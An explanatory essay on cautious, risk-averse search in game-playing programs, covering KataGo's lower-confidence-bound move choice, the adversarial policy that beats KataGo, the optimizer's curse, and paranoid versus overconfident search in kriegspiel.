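# Risk-averse game search: what caution costs in playing strength and buys in robustness

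## Cautious search and how its cost is measured

Strong programs for chess, Go and similar games usually combine a tree search with an evaluator. The tree search looks ahead through possible moves and replies. The evaluator, a neural network in most current programs, estimates how likely a position is to end in a win. The search chooses a move by combining the evaluator's scores for the positions it reaches.

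Risk-averse search, or cautious search, marks down moves whose value is uncertain, or assumes more damaging replies from the opponent than the program would otherwise expect. Designers want this because evaluators make mistakes, and an opponent who knows where the mistakes lie can steer the game towards them. However, a program that avoids uncertain moves will sometimes avoid the best one, and so may lose strength against ordinary opponents. Its play may also become passive and predictable, which would give attackers something new to exploit. Developers who compete on strength may then leave the safeguard out. Evidence on these points comes from theory, controlled matches, attackers trained against particular programs, and the record of what developers have kept in the systems they release.

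### How the search picks a move

Most strong Go programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of positions one position at a time. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes the version in KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. A neural network with two main outputs guides the search. The policy gives each legal move a probability of being good, and the value output is the evaluator. Starting from the position on the board, the search walks down the tree and at each step follows the move *a* with the highest total of

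Q(a) + C × P(a) × √(N_total) / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average evaluator score of all positions examined so far beneath the move, P(a) is the policy's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of earlier walks through it, and N_total is the sum of those counts over all available moves. C is a constant, set to 1.1 in Wu's paper. Q(a) favours moves that have scored well. The other term, which shrinks as N(a) grows, favours moves with high policy probability that the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

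Each walk is a playout. When a walk steps outside the existing tree, the search adds the new position, the network scores it, and the search updates the average of every position along the path to include that score. The usual measure of search effort is the number of visits, which also counts earlier work that still applies. In KataGo's official settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, a limit of 200 visits with 50 carried over from the previous turn leaves 150 new playouts.

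When the search budget runs out, the program has to choose a move. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) lists two common rules for this choice, playing the move with the most visits and playing the move with the best average. The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays the most-visited move, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025).

### Why an evaluator's error can survive the search

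Looking ahead corrects many mistakes. If a move leads into a trap, some playouts will reach the resulting lost positions, the evaluator will score them as lost, and the move's average will fall. It can fall slowly, though, because the search passes an average up the tree, whereas in a two-player game only the opponent's best reply should count. *Monte-Carlo Game Tree Search* (Hsu, 2025) explains that programs average over all replies because a limited sample cannot reliably show which ones are bad. Suppose one reply refutes a move, and the evaluator gives 0 to every position after that reply and 0.95 to every other position after the move. If 10 of 1,000 playouts have gone through the refutation, the move still averages about 0.94, although its true value is 0.

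In that example, the refutation looks strong as soon as the search tries it, so the search will give it more playouts. The refutation is harder to find when the evaluator keeps giving a high score for several moves after the decisive mistake, because the search then has no signal that separates it from harmless replies. A policy that gives the refutation a low probability delays the discovery further. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) gives a worst case for the selection rule used by AlphaZero and its descendants. In an artificial chain of decisions with the largest reward at the far end, the search effort needed to find that reward can grow faster than exponentially with the length of the chain. Real games rarely have this structure, but an attacker can look for positions that come close to it.

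The same error can recur throughout the tree. KataGo's notes on its methods describe tactics that the network persistently rates as promising, so the search explores them in branch after branch and finds a bad result each time. In the worst case, the search never finds the bad result. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared the program with an exact solver on Go endgame puzzles. In one puzzle, KataGo settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. Its estimated win rates for the losing moves stayed high throughout, so the longer search was still relying on inaccurate estimates.

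### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed how far an opponent can exploit such errors. They trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary learned by playing against the victim, and during its own search it could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. It learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then to surround the ring and capture it.

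The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate to be much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games each, the last two win rates have a margin of error of more than ten percentage points either way. The adversary is still a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and a public copy that played over 2,300 games on a Go server ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

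KataGo's evaluator typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a lost game, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues took ten lost games against an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. At the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose the wrong move in all ten positions, and at 500,000 visits it chose the right one in eight. More search helps, but the adversary can also train against victims that search more. After it trained against victims with up to 131,072 visits, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, up from 6.4, which made the capture harder for the search to foresee. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

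### Where caution can enter

If search alone does not remove the error, a designer can try to make the program allow for it. One way is to subtract a penalty for the evaluator's likely error from the score of each new position, but that error is difficult to estimate. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) estimates the learned evaluator's uncertainty at each new position and carries an upper bound on it up the tree. A program can use such an estimate to avoid doubtful positions or to seek them out and learn from them. Ordinary programs are already slightly pessimistic when they score new moves. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, Leela Chess Zero starts an untried move below the value of its parent position, on the assumption that unexplored moves are probably worse.

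Caution can also enter where the search combines scores up the tree. A designer might give bad replies extra weight in the average, or give doubtful scores less weight. KataGo does the latter. Its network predicts its own short-term error, and the search counts a playout that ends in an uncertain position as only a fraction of a playout. This is weaker than strict risk aversion, because doubtful low scores lose weight just as doubtful high scores do, so the average can move up or down. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty* (2023) alters all four steps of the search (selection, expansion, simulation and the updating of averages) to direct it away from parts of the game that the program models badly. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, this beat ordinary search when the program's model of the game was imperfect, though the benefit depended heavily on the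 precision of the uncertainty estimates.

The simplest place is the final choice of move. The search runs as usual, and the program then ranks the candidates by a lower confidence bound (LCB):

LCB(a) = Q(a) − k × σ(a)

Q(a) is again the move's estimated value, σ(a) is the estimated uncertainty of that value, and the caution coefficient k sets how heavily uncertainty counts. Suppose move A has Q = 0.60 and σ = 0.01, and move B has Q = 0.62 and σ = 0.03. With k = 0 the program plays B. The two bounds are equal at k = 1, and for any larger k the program plays A. KataGo's settings file turns this rule on by default with k = 5 and limits it to moves with at least 15% as many visits as the most visited one. KataGo's developer, in a remark quoted in the forum thread *KataGo Parameters* (2023), said the rule makes the program stronger in matches by 100 Elo or more.

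How much protection the formula gives depends on what σ measures. A confidence bound on an average normally takes σ from the number of scores beneath a move and how much they vary, so it guards well against a move that looks good only because the search has barely tested it. But if the evaluator makes the same mistake in every position beneath a move, the scores agree, σ is small, and the penalty nearly vanishes. This happened in Husna and Müller's puzzle, where the losing moves kept high lower bounds as well as high win rates. Catching a shared error requires a σ from another source, such as a network trained to predict the evaluator's mistakes, though that network may also miss some kinds of mistake.

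### What "risk-averse" can mean

Researchers use "risk-averse" for several attitudes that can recommend different moves. In economics and much of machine learning, it means disliking variable outcomes. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) builds a search of this kind for decision problems with random results. Its objective, the entropic risk measure, replaces the average of a payoff X with −(1/β) × ln E[exp(−βX)], where E is the average and a larger β means more aversion. In a game with only wins (X = 1) and losses (X = 0), this quantity depends only on the probability of winning and rises with it, so when those probabilities are known, a risk-averse player and a neutral one choose the same move. They can choose differently when draws are possible. If a draw is worth 0.5 and β = 1, the risk-averse player values a certain draw at 0.5 and an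 even gamble between winning and losing at only 0.38, although the two have the same average.

A program can be cautious because its evaluation of a position may be wrong, even if it does not penalize variable results. This uncertainty can arise even in games without chance. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* treats it as a separate source of uncertainty that remains even when the program has the exact rules, because the evaluator was trained on a limited set of games. The attack on KataGo exploits this kind of uncertainty, and the LCB formula accounts for it only as far as σ captures it.

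A program can also assume that its opponent is stronger or better informed than it has reason to expect. In a card game, it might plan as though the opponent could see its hand. KataGo has a setting that ranges from −3 to 3, and at negative values it plays as if it were much weaker than its opponent. It then chooses safe or aggressive moves depending on who is ahead, so its play is not always safer. These methods do not require an estimate of the evaluator's error, but even a stronger imagined opponent will overlook the same trap if it relies on the same faulty evaluator.

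### Measuring lost strength

Playing strength means results against ordinary opponents, who try to play well and have not trained against the program in question. The usual unit is Elo. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of about 64%. Conversely, a score of s in a match, written as a fraction, implies a lead of 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)). Winning 60 games out of 100 therefore implies a lead of about 70 points. Winning four out of five implies about 240, but the margin of error with only five games is very large.

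Detecting a small loss of strength takes a very long match. Near equality, each Elo point is worth about 0.144 percentage points of score, so a cautious setting that loses 10 Elo scores about 48.6% against the same program with k = 0. Without draws, the standard error of the score over n games is about 0.5/√n, so the gap of 1.4 points equals two standard errors when n is about 4,800. If the true loss is 10 Elo, a match of that length will show a gap of two standard errors or more only about half the time, and raising this to four times in five takes about 9,500 games. Draws reduce the scatter, and if half the games are drawn, the required number of games halves. A loss of 100 Elo can be detected in about 50 games. A short match that finds "no significant loss" from caution may therefore be compatible with a loss that developers would care about.

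The measured loss of strength also depends on the match conditions. If estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, the resulting loss shows up in a match at equal time but not in one at equal visits. KataGo's default settings cut its search to 40% of normal once its estimated chance of winning passes 95%, and testers should disable this in controlled matches, according to the settings file.

### Measuring robustness

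A match result does not show how a program would fare against an adversary, however long the match. Elo represents strength as a single number. Wang and colleagues' adversary scored 97.3% against a version of KataGo that outplays every human. By the Elo formula, that score would rate the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so no single rating can fit both results.

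The theoretical measure of robustness is exploitability, which is how much more than the value of the game the best possible opponent can obtain against a given strategy. If the players alternate colours in Go and a win counts as 1, the value of the game to each side is 0.5. An adversary's 97.3% win rate then shows an exploitability of at least 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5. This is only a lower bound because nobody can compute the best response in a game as large as Go. A failed attack doesn't set an upper bound, since a better one may exist.

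Stopping a known adversary is only a weak test of a defence, because a newly trained adversary may still beat it. Before finding the ring attack, Wang and colleagues had trained an adversary that tricked KataGo into passing too early when it played without search. After they added a hand-written rule to prevent this, that adversary lost all 1,000 of its games, but the newly trained ring-capturing adversary won 95.7% of its games against the defended program at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report the same pattern for networks retrained to resist the ring attack, with one adversary's win rate rising from 0% to 92% after further training.

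Raising k can lead to the same mistake because it changes which positions arise. An adversary trained at k = 0 may fail only because its victim no longer plays the moves it expects. Wang and colleagues raise this problem for extra search, where a victim may lose less often because it forms fewer rings, without judging rings any better. A fair test requires training a new adversary against the cautious program and reporting how much computation the attacker had. That amount can vary widely. Training the adversary that exploited passing took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and training the ring-capturing one took 14%.

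Each setting of a program can be plotted on a chart with two axes, one for Elo against ordinary opponents and one for the win rate of a newly trained adversary. With the passing rule as a defense, the program won 461 of 1,000 games against the undefended version at 2,048 visits, a loss of about 27 Elo with a margin of roughly 22 either way. The defense barely helped against the ring-capturing adversary, which won 95.7% of games against the defended program and 97.3% against the undefended one. Varying k would trace a path across the same chart. As Tseng and colleagues point out, Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and robust performance, so a change to the search can in principle improve both or make both worse.

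## What theory says about when caution costs strength

A program that could search every line to the end of the game would lose almost no strength by assuming the worst about its opponent. Real programs stop searching early and rely on an evaluator, so a penalty for uncertainty can raise, lower or not change their strength, depending on the errors in the evaluator's scores. A program that guards against every reply also cannot take full advantage of an opponent's predictable mistakes.

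### Exact search

Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian's *Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games* compares two opposite assumptions about the opponent. A paranoid search assumes that the opponent will always find the worst reply for the program, so on the opponent's turn it scores the position at the lowest value among the replies. An overconfident search assumes that the opponent moves at random, so it uses the average value instead. On the program's turn, both searches use the highest value available. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

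In games where both players see the whole board, paranoid search to the end of the game is the same as minimax search, the standard definition of perfect play. Parker and colleagues prove that overconfident search to the end of the game is also perfect if the game is finite and always ends in a win or a loss.

The proof works backwards from the final positions to show that a position has an overconfident value of exactly 1 if the program can force a win from it, and a value below 1 otherwise. This is true when the game is over. Suppose it is true of all positions up to some distance from the end, and consider a position one move further back. If the program is to move and has a winning move, that move has value 1, so the position does too. If it has no winning move, every move has a value below 1, so the highest value is also below 1. If the opponent is to move and every reply leaves the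 program winning, the average is 1. If at least one reply stops the program from forcing a win, that reply has a value below 1, so the average is also below 1.

A winning move has a value of 1, so it always ranks above a losing one. The average for a losing move can still be far too high, but this does no harm as long as a winning move is available.

When every move loses against perfect play, paranoid search scores them all −1 and cannot distinguish between them. Overconfident search picks the move that gives the opponent the most chances to go wrong. If one losing move has a single refutation among ten replies and another has nine, overconfident search picks the first and wins nine times out of ten against a random opponent. Even with exact search, pure worst-case reasoning can give up points against weak players, but only in positions that are already lost. A designer can recover those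 points by using the average to break ties.

The theorem fails when draws are possible, because a draw adds a third value, 0, between a loss (-1) and a win (1). Suppose the program can either force a draw or play a risky move to which the opponent has ten replies, nine that lose for the opponent and one that wins. The risky move has an average value of 0.8, so overconfident search plays it and loses to a good player. Paranoid search takes the draw. If a draw counts as half a point, paranoid search scores 0.5 points more than overconfident search against a perfect opponent and 0.4 less against a random one. In Parker and colleagues' matches with no hidden moves, the two searches did equally well in artificial games without ties, and paranoid search did slightly better in a simplified version of kalah, a seed-sowing game in which ties are possible.

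The theorem also fails when search depth is limited, because its proof relies on every forced win having a value of 1. A search that stops early has only an evaluator's estimates of the chance of winning. Suppose one move allows two replies that both leave the program with a score of 0.6, and another allows replies that leave it with 0.9 and 0.4. Overconfident search prefers the second move, with an average of 0.65, and paranoid search prefers the first. If the scores are accurate, paranoid search is right against a good opponent. Go normally has no draws, because White receives fractional compensation points for moving second, but no program can search a full-size game to the end. The theorem therefore covers neither Go nor chess as programs play them.

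Averaging can weaken play when the search is limited. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) built artificial game trees 20 moves deep in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*. One opening move led to a forced win and the other to a forced loss, but they arranged the final scores so that the losing move looked better in a small sample. When the win was easy to find and the refutation of the wrong move lay deep in the tree, Monte Carlo search needed about 560 playouts to settle on the winning move if its earliest samples favoured that move, and about 3,800 if they favoured the wrong one.

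Recovery is slow because the old scores stay in the average. If a position has an average of v after n playouts, and every later playout is a win, the search needs

n × (t − v) / (1 − t)

more playouts to raise the average to t. With n = 1,000, v = 0 and t = 0.7, that is about 2,300. Taking the value of the worst reply would avoid the delay, but Ramanujan and colleagues warn that simple minimaxing of this kind tends to be "very brittle". One likely reason is that the lowest of many noisy scores is often low because of an error.

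### Noisy evaluation

Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the option with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. An option can have a high estimate because it is good or because it was overestimated by chance, and choosing the highest estimate favours both.

The effect grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a passage from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, which puts the average disappointment at about 85% of the standard deviation of the estimates for three equally good options and about twice the standard deviation for 30. The effect shrinks as the true values move apart. According to a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, choosing among three options with true values one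 standard deviation apart gives a disappointment of 0.54 standard deviations and a correct choice 73% of the time. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

The same effect also tends to make the result too low when a search takes the lowest of the scores after the opponent's replies. Suppose the evaluator's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, and all the replies are equally good. A move that allows 30 replies will then look about 0.10 worse than it is, and a move that allows three will look about 0.04 worse. A worst-case search would therefore lean towards moves that leave the opponent few replies, whether or not those moves are better. Real errors are partly shared between similar positions, which weakens this bias.

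Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The program starts from what it knows about such moves in general and moves each estimate towards that starting point, by more if the estimate is less reliable. If the true values of moves follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, and an estimate Q has a bell-curve error with standard deviation σ, the corrected value is

m + (Q − m) × s² / (s² + σ²)

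Take m = 0.50 and s = 0.05, and consider three moves.

| Move | Estimate Q | Error σ | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.512 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.534 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.550 |

Between A and B, a program with no caution plays A, although B is better by about 0.022. The lower confidence bound Q − kσ ranks B above A once k exceeds 0.25, so here even mild caution improves play. Between C and B, C is better, and a program with no caution plays it. Once k exceeds 2, the program plays B instead, which lowers its win probability by about 0.015. If this happened once in every game between evenly matched programs, the cautious one would lose roughly 10 Elo, a difference that takes thousands of games to detect.

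No single k is right for every move, because the penalty depends only on σ, while the Bayesian correction also grows with the distance between Q and m. Matching the correction exactly would require k to be about 0.48 for A, 0.28 for B and 1 for C. If a move scores below m, the correction raises its estimate. An estimate of 0.44 with an error of 0.10 becomes 0.488, whereas 0.46 with an error of 0.02 becomes 0.466, so the more uncertain move is the better choice. A lower confidence bound picks the other move for every k ≥ 0.

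The right amount of caution also depends on s, the standard deviation of the moves' true values, which the program has to estimate. If s is only 0.02, the corrected value of C falls to 0.514 and that of B to 0.520, so a program with k above 2 is right to reject C. A designer who tunes k on quiet positions, where most moves are about equally good, may therefore choose a value that is too high for sharp positions.

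The penalty doesn't change the program's choice when all the candidate moves have the same σ, because the program subtracts the same amount from each, or when the move with the highest estimate is already the most certain. It helps when an uncertain move ranks first mainly because of a lucky error, but it hurts when that move would still rank first after the Bayesian correction and the penalty drops it below another move.

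Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied how likely each of these outcomes is. In their setting, a program must pick one of several options using a fixed set of noisy results. The end of a search is similar, since some moves have thousands of visits and others only a few. Their rules rank each option by its average result plus α/√n, where n is the number of results for that option. A negative α gives a lower confidence bound, zero gives the plain average, and a positive α rewards uncertainty. They compared the rules by regret, the average amount by which the chosen option falls short of the best one.

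In the worst case, all of these rules have the same guarantee up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α is not too large in either direction. In particular cases, their results depend on which options have data. A lower confidence bound does well when at least one good option has plenty of data, whereas rewarding uncertainty does well when there is enough data on all the inferior options to rule them out. The first condition is usually easier to meet. If three of ten options, picked at random, have plenty of data, the lower confidence bound has the smaller upper limit on regret with probability at least 119/120. In simulations with 100 options, the lower confidence bound did best when the data concentrated on a good option, and rewarding uncertainty did best when the near-optimal options had little data.

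Monte Carlo tree search gives most of its visits to moves that look good, so at least one good move usually has plenty of data. This may explain the strength gain that KataGo's developer reported for its lower-bound rule. The rule should do worse where the policy gives the best move a low probability and the search barely examines it. Xiao and colleagues also assume that the results are independent and scatter around the true value. That assumption fails when an evaluator repeats the same mistake throughout a branch.

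### Imperfect opponents

A cautious program can give up points even when it knows the value of every outcome. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the only equilibrium is to play each throw a third of the time, as *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes. A player who follows this strategy scores 0 on average against everyone, including opponents who play badly.

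Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the player loses every round. A compromise is to play paper in 20% of rounds and the equilibrium mix in the rest. This averages 0.05 against the original opponent and, at worst, loses an average of 0.2.

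A player willing to risk 0.2 can earn 0.10, twice what the compromise earns, by leaving rock at a third and taking probability only from scissors, which does worst against this opponent.

| Strategy (rock / paper / scissors) | Average against this opponent | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (33% / 33% / 33%) | 0 | 0 |
| 20% paper, otherwise equilibrium (27% / 47% / 27%) | 0.05 | −0.20 |
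| Probability moved from scissors to paper (33% / 53% / 13%) | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| No scissors (33% / 67% / 0%) | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always paper (0% / 100% / 0%) | 0.25 | −1 |

Dropping scissors keeps two-thirds of the profit of always playing paper, at a third of the risk. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) reports a similar trade-off in larger games for restricted Nash response, which optimises against a mixture of the predicted opponent and a worst-case one. It makes slightly less profit but is much less exploitable.

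McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if its worst-case payoff is at most ε below a safe value. Both strategies in the table with a worst case of −0.20 are ε-safe for ε = 0.2. The right ε depends on how likely the opponent is to be setting a trap. Always playing paper earns 0.25 if the prediction is right and loses 1 if the opponent has switched to scissors, so it beats the equilibrium on average if the chance of a trap is below 20%.

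A player can sometimes exploit an opponent without taking any risk overall. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) summarises methods by Ganzfried and Sandholm that exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing the value of the game on average. The methods rely on gifts, which are mistakes by the opponent that give the player more than that value. The player can then risk what the gifts have gained. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because an opponent who plays too much rock still loses nothing against the equilibrium strategy. The player can therefore profit only by becoming exploitable.

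Refusing to take that risk can greatly reduce a program's win rate in a tournament. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, a forum post about programming contests, reports that the top programs won close to 80% of their matches against the field. A program that played the equilibrium would win about half of its decisive matches, no matter how weak the field was.

Worst-case play weakens a program less in chess and Go, because an opponent's serious mistake improves even a drawn or lost position, and a program that plays the best move benefits without having predicted the mistake. It weakens the program mainly in drawn or lost positions, where the program could set a trap that a perfect opponent would avoid.

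Hidden information makes paranoid search more cautious than equilibrium play. According to Parker and colleagues, equilibrium play assumes that the opponent knows the probability of each move the player might make, while paranoid search assumes that the opponent knows the move itself. In rock-paper-scissors, paranoid search therefore treats every throw as a certain loss and gives no guidance on which to choose. This may partly explain why overconfident search generally beat paranoid search in their games with hidden moves.

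### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

The best-known argument that robustness must reduce ordinary performance comes from image classification. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which a classifier must guess a label, +1 or −1, from a long list of numbers. The first number matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the others is almost pure noise with a slight lean towards the label, but there are so many that their average reveals the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker can shift every number by a small amount, too little to disguise the first number but enough to make all the others lean the other way.

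After the attack, an example with the label +1 and a correct reliable number looks just like an ordinary example with the label −1 whose reliable number happens to be wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it must get one of them wrong. The ordinary examples with a wrong reliable number make up 5% of the total. A classifier that is 99% accurate can therefore fail on at most a fifth of them, which means that it succeeds on at most about a fifth of the attacked examples. Tsipras and colleagues prove the general limit. If the reliable number is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

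δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can reach at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can reach at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable number gets 95% with or without an attack. Unlimited training data would not change these figures, because the conflict lies in the task itself.

Real images may not have this structure. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that images of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and attributes the observed trade-off to current training methods. Human vision is also evidence against a strict trade-off, since people recognise most images accurately and small pixel changes do not fool them.

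Tseng and colleagues claim that Go has no such trade-off because the game is zero-sum and inherently adversarial. They state this in one sentence without proof, but the reason is easy to reconstruct. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the right answer to the same input depends on whether an attacker has altered it, whereas in Go, a position's winning moves are the same whether an ordinary opponent or an adversary led the game there, given the same rules and any earlier moves that affect repetition.

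In games that can only be won or lost, a program can be impossible to exploit and also score as much as possible against a particular opponent. It does this by playing a winning move whenever one exists and otherwise playing the move that gives that opponent the best chance of going wrong. It never gives up a won position, so no adversary can exploit it. It also makes the most of every lost position, so no other strategy would score more against that opponent. The two goals can conflict in chess, where a program may have to give up a certain draw to get the highest average score against a weak opponent, and they conflict in rock-paper-scissors from the first throw.

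This argument concerns perfect players, and real Go programs are far from perfect. A network of limited size that learns to judge rare attack positions may have less capacity left for ordinary ones. A larger network can handle both, but each evaluation takes longer, so the program completes fewer visits in the same time. How serious this problem is in Go is an empirical question. In image classification, Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found that networks built for robustness had enough capacity to fit their training images robustly but had difficulty generalising to new ones.

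Prach and Lampert argue that the main obstacle is the amount of data. They prove that for any number of training examples, there are tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet every learning method has less than 51% accuracy under attack, averaged over the tasks. In their construction, an arbitrary rule determines the label from a combination of large features, and one tiny extra feature also reveals it. An ordinary classifier can rely on the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule from examples. With a million examples, 26 large features are enough to prevent this, since they have about 67 million combinations and the training set covers fewer than 2% of them.

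A Go evaluator could face a milder version of this problem. It would be easy to learn a shortcut that judges a group's safety correctly in nearly all ordinary games, but learning the exact rule might require many examples of strange positions. Generating those examples leaves less training for ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues gave adversarial games a larger share of a program's training than KataGo's developer had, and said they were more willing to accept a loss in ordinary strength.

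Caution during search has drawbacks of its own. If a program estimates uncertainty by comparing the scores of five separate networks of the same size, it can make only about a fifth as many visits in the same time. The estimates will also contain errors, and the penalty multiplies those errors by k. Suppose two moves have the same true uncertainty of 0.03, but the program estimates it at 0.02 for one and 0.04 for the other. With k = 5, the penalties differ by 0.10, so the program could reject a move that is better by nearly 0.10 in win probability. Ranking moves by Q − kσ also creates a second optimizer's curse, because it favours moves whose uncertainty the program has underestimated, and an adversary would look for those moves.

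Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, describe the general form of this trade-off for linear optimization, where a planner chooses the best plan under constraints with uncertain data. A robust plan remains workable if the data change, but it is usually worse than the ordinary optimum if they turn out as expected. This loss is the price of robustness. Planning for every number to take its worst value at once can make the loss very large, so Bertsimas and Sim let the planner set how many uncertain numbers in each constraint may go wrong together. Zero gives the ordinary optimum, and the maximum gives the full worst case. The caution coefficient k plays a similar role in a game program.

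In their problem, caution can never improve the result, because no plan can beat the optimum on the data that define it. A game program has only estimates of its moves' values, so the move with the highest estimate may not be the best one. A moderate penalty for risk can then improve the ranking of moves and raise playing strength.

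## Match results in games with hidden information

Several researchers have played matches between versions of a program that differ mainly in how pessimistic they are. Many of these matches use games with hidden information, where a search can assume the worst about both the opponent's next move and what the opponent has or knows. The experiments therefore mostly test caution about the opponent, and provide less evidence about penalties for an evaluator's own uncertainty, such as the lower confidence bound.

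### Paranoid and overconfident search

In Parker and colleagues' hidden-information experiments, the paranoid player assumes the worst about both the hidden position and the opponent's reply, while the overconfident player averages over both. Because the players differ in both assumptions, the matches cannot show which difference matters more.

The first matches used three small games in which the researchers hid a chosen share of each player's moves from the other. Two were artificial games that always end in a win or a loss, and the third was simplified kalah. Games lasted ten moves in total, so both players could search to the end. The two players had been about equal with no moves hidden, but the overconfident player won more games when some were hidden, and its lead generally grew as that share increased.

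The only exceptions were in Kalah, when each player had only two moves to choose from. The paranoid player did better with 20% or 40% of moves hidden, and the overconfident player did better at 60%. The paranoid player likely did better at the lower levels because few choices and few hidden moves leave only a handful of possible positions, so the worst one has a fair chance of being the real one.

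Kriegspiel, a much harder test, is chess in which neither player sees the other's pieces and a referee announces captures and rejects illegal moves. Parker and colleagues gave each player 30 seconds a move and played 500 games for each pair of search depths, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. *Overconfidence or Paranoia?* (Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian, 2006) reported their similar earlier matches as percentages of wins and losses. The table gives the overconfident player's average result in the later matches, with the 2006 result in brackets.

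| Overconfident player's depth | Paranoid, depth 1 | Paranoid, depth 2 | Paranoid, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.084 (+0.07) | +0.186 (+0.18) | +0.190 (+0.20) |
| 2 | +0.140 (+0.13) | +0.120 (+0.14) | +0.156 (+0.27) |
| 3 | +0.170 (+0.10) | +0.278 (−0.01) | +0.154 (+0.02) |

The later results correspond to leads of about 30 to 100 Elo. The two sets of results agree closely when the overconfident player searched to depth 1. When it searched to depth 3, its lead over the paranoid players that searched deeper almost vanished in the 2006 results but was large in the later ones. The matches therefore show more reliably that the overconfident player was stronger than by how much.

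Some of these matches also produced a small Elo difference even though one player won nearly all the decisive games. When both players searched to depth 1 in 2006, the overconfident player won 8% of games and lost 1%. The rest were draws, partly because the researchers stopped every game after 160 moves, counting both sides.

Both players also faced a third program, HS, which treats the hidden-information game as a collection of ordinary chess games. The next table gives the average results from the later study, with 95% margins, and the average number of possible positions the players could sample at each depth.

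| Depth | Paranoid against HS | Overconfident against HS | Positions sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.066 ± 0.020 | +0.194 ± 0.038 | 1,683 |
| 2 | +0.032 ± 0.035 | +0.122 ± 0.040 | 321 |
| 3 | +0.024 ± 0.038 | +0.012 ± 0.042 | 67 |

The overconfident player was clearly better at depths 1 and 2. At depth 3, the results show no clear difference between the two players, or between either of them and HS. Parker and colleagues suggest that 67 positions may be too few for either player to do much better than random.

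### Why extreme paranoia turns into random play

A kriegspiel player often has to consider a huge number of possible positions, and almost any move is a disaster in at least one of them. A paranoid search, which scores each move by its worst case, then gives every move about the same terrible score and picks one at random. Even when the scores differ, the search can miss good chances. It chooses a move that neither wins nor loses in any possible position over one that wins in thousands of them and loses in one.

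In the 2006 matches against an opponent that moved at random, the paranoid player won 5% of games and lost 2% at depth 1 and 30 seconds a move. When two random players meet, each wins about 6%. The overconfident player won 48% and lost 1%, but it expects random replies, so this opponent suited it perfectly. Tripling the thinking time did not help the paranoid player at depth 1, which then won 4% and lost 4%. Parker and colleagues explain that it had already found a sufficiently bad position in 30 seconds and gained nothing from finding a worse one.

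A smaller sample can help a paranoid search, because it may miss the rare position that makes a good move look bad. Suppose a move loses in 1% of the possible positions. A random sample of 1,683 positions will almost certainly include one of them, but a sample of 67 will miss them all about half the time. This may partly explain why the paranoid player did worst at depth 1, where its samples were largest. At depths 2 and 3 it won 29% and 22% of its games against the random opponent, so it was no longer playing at random.

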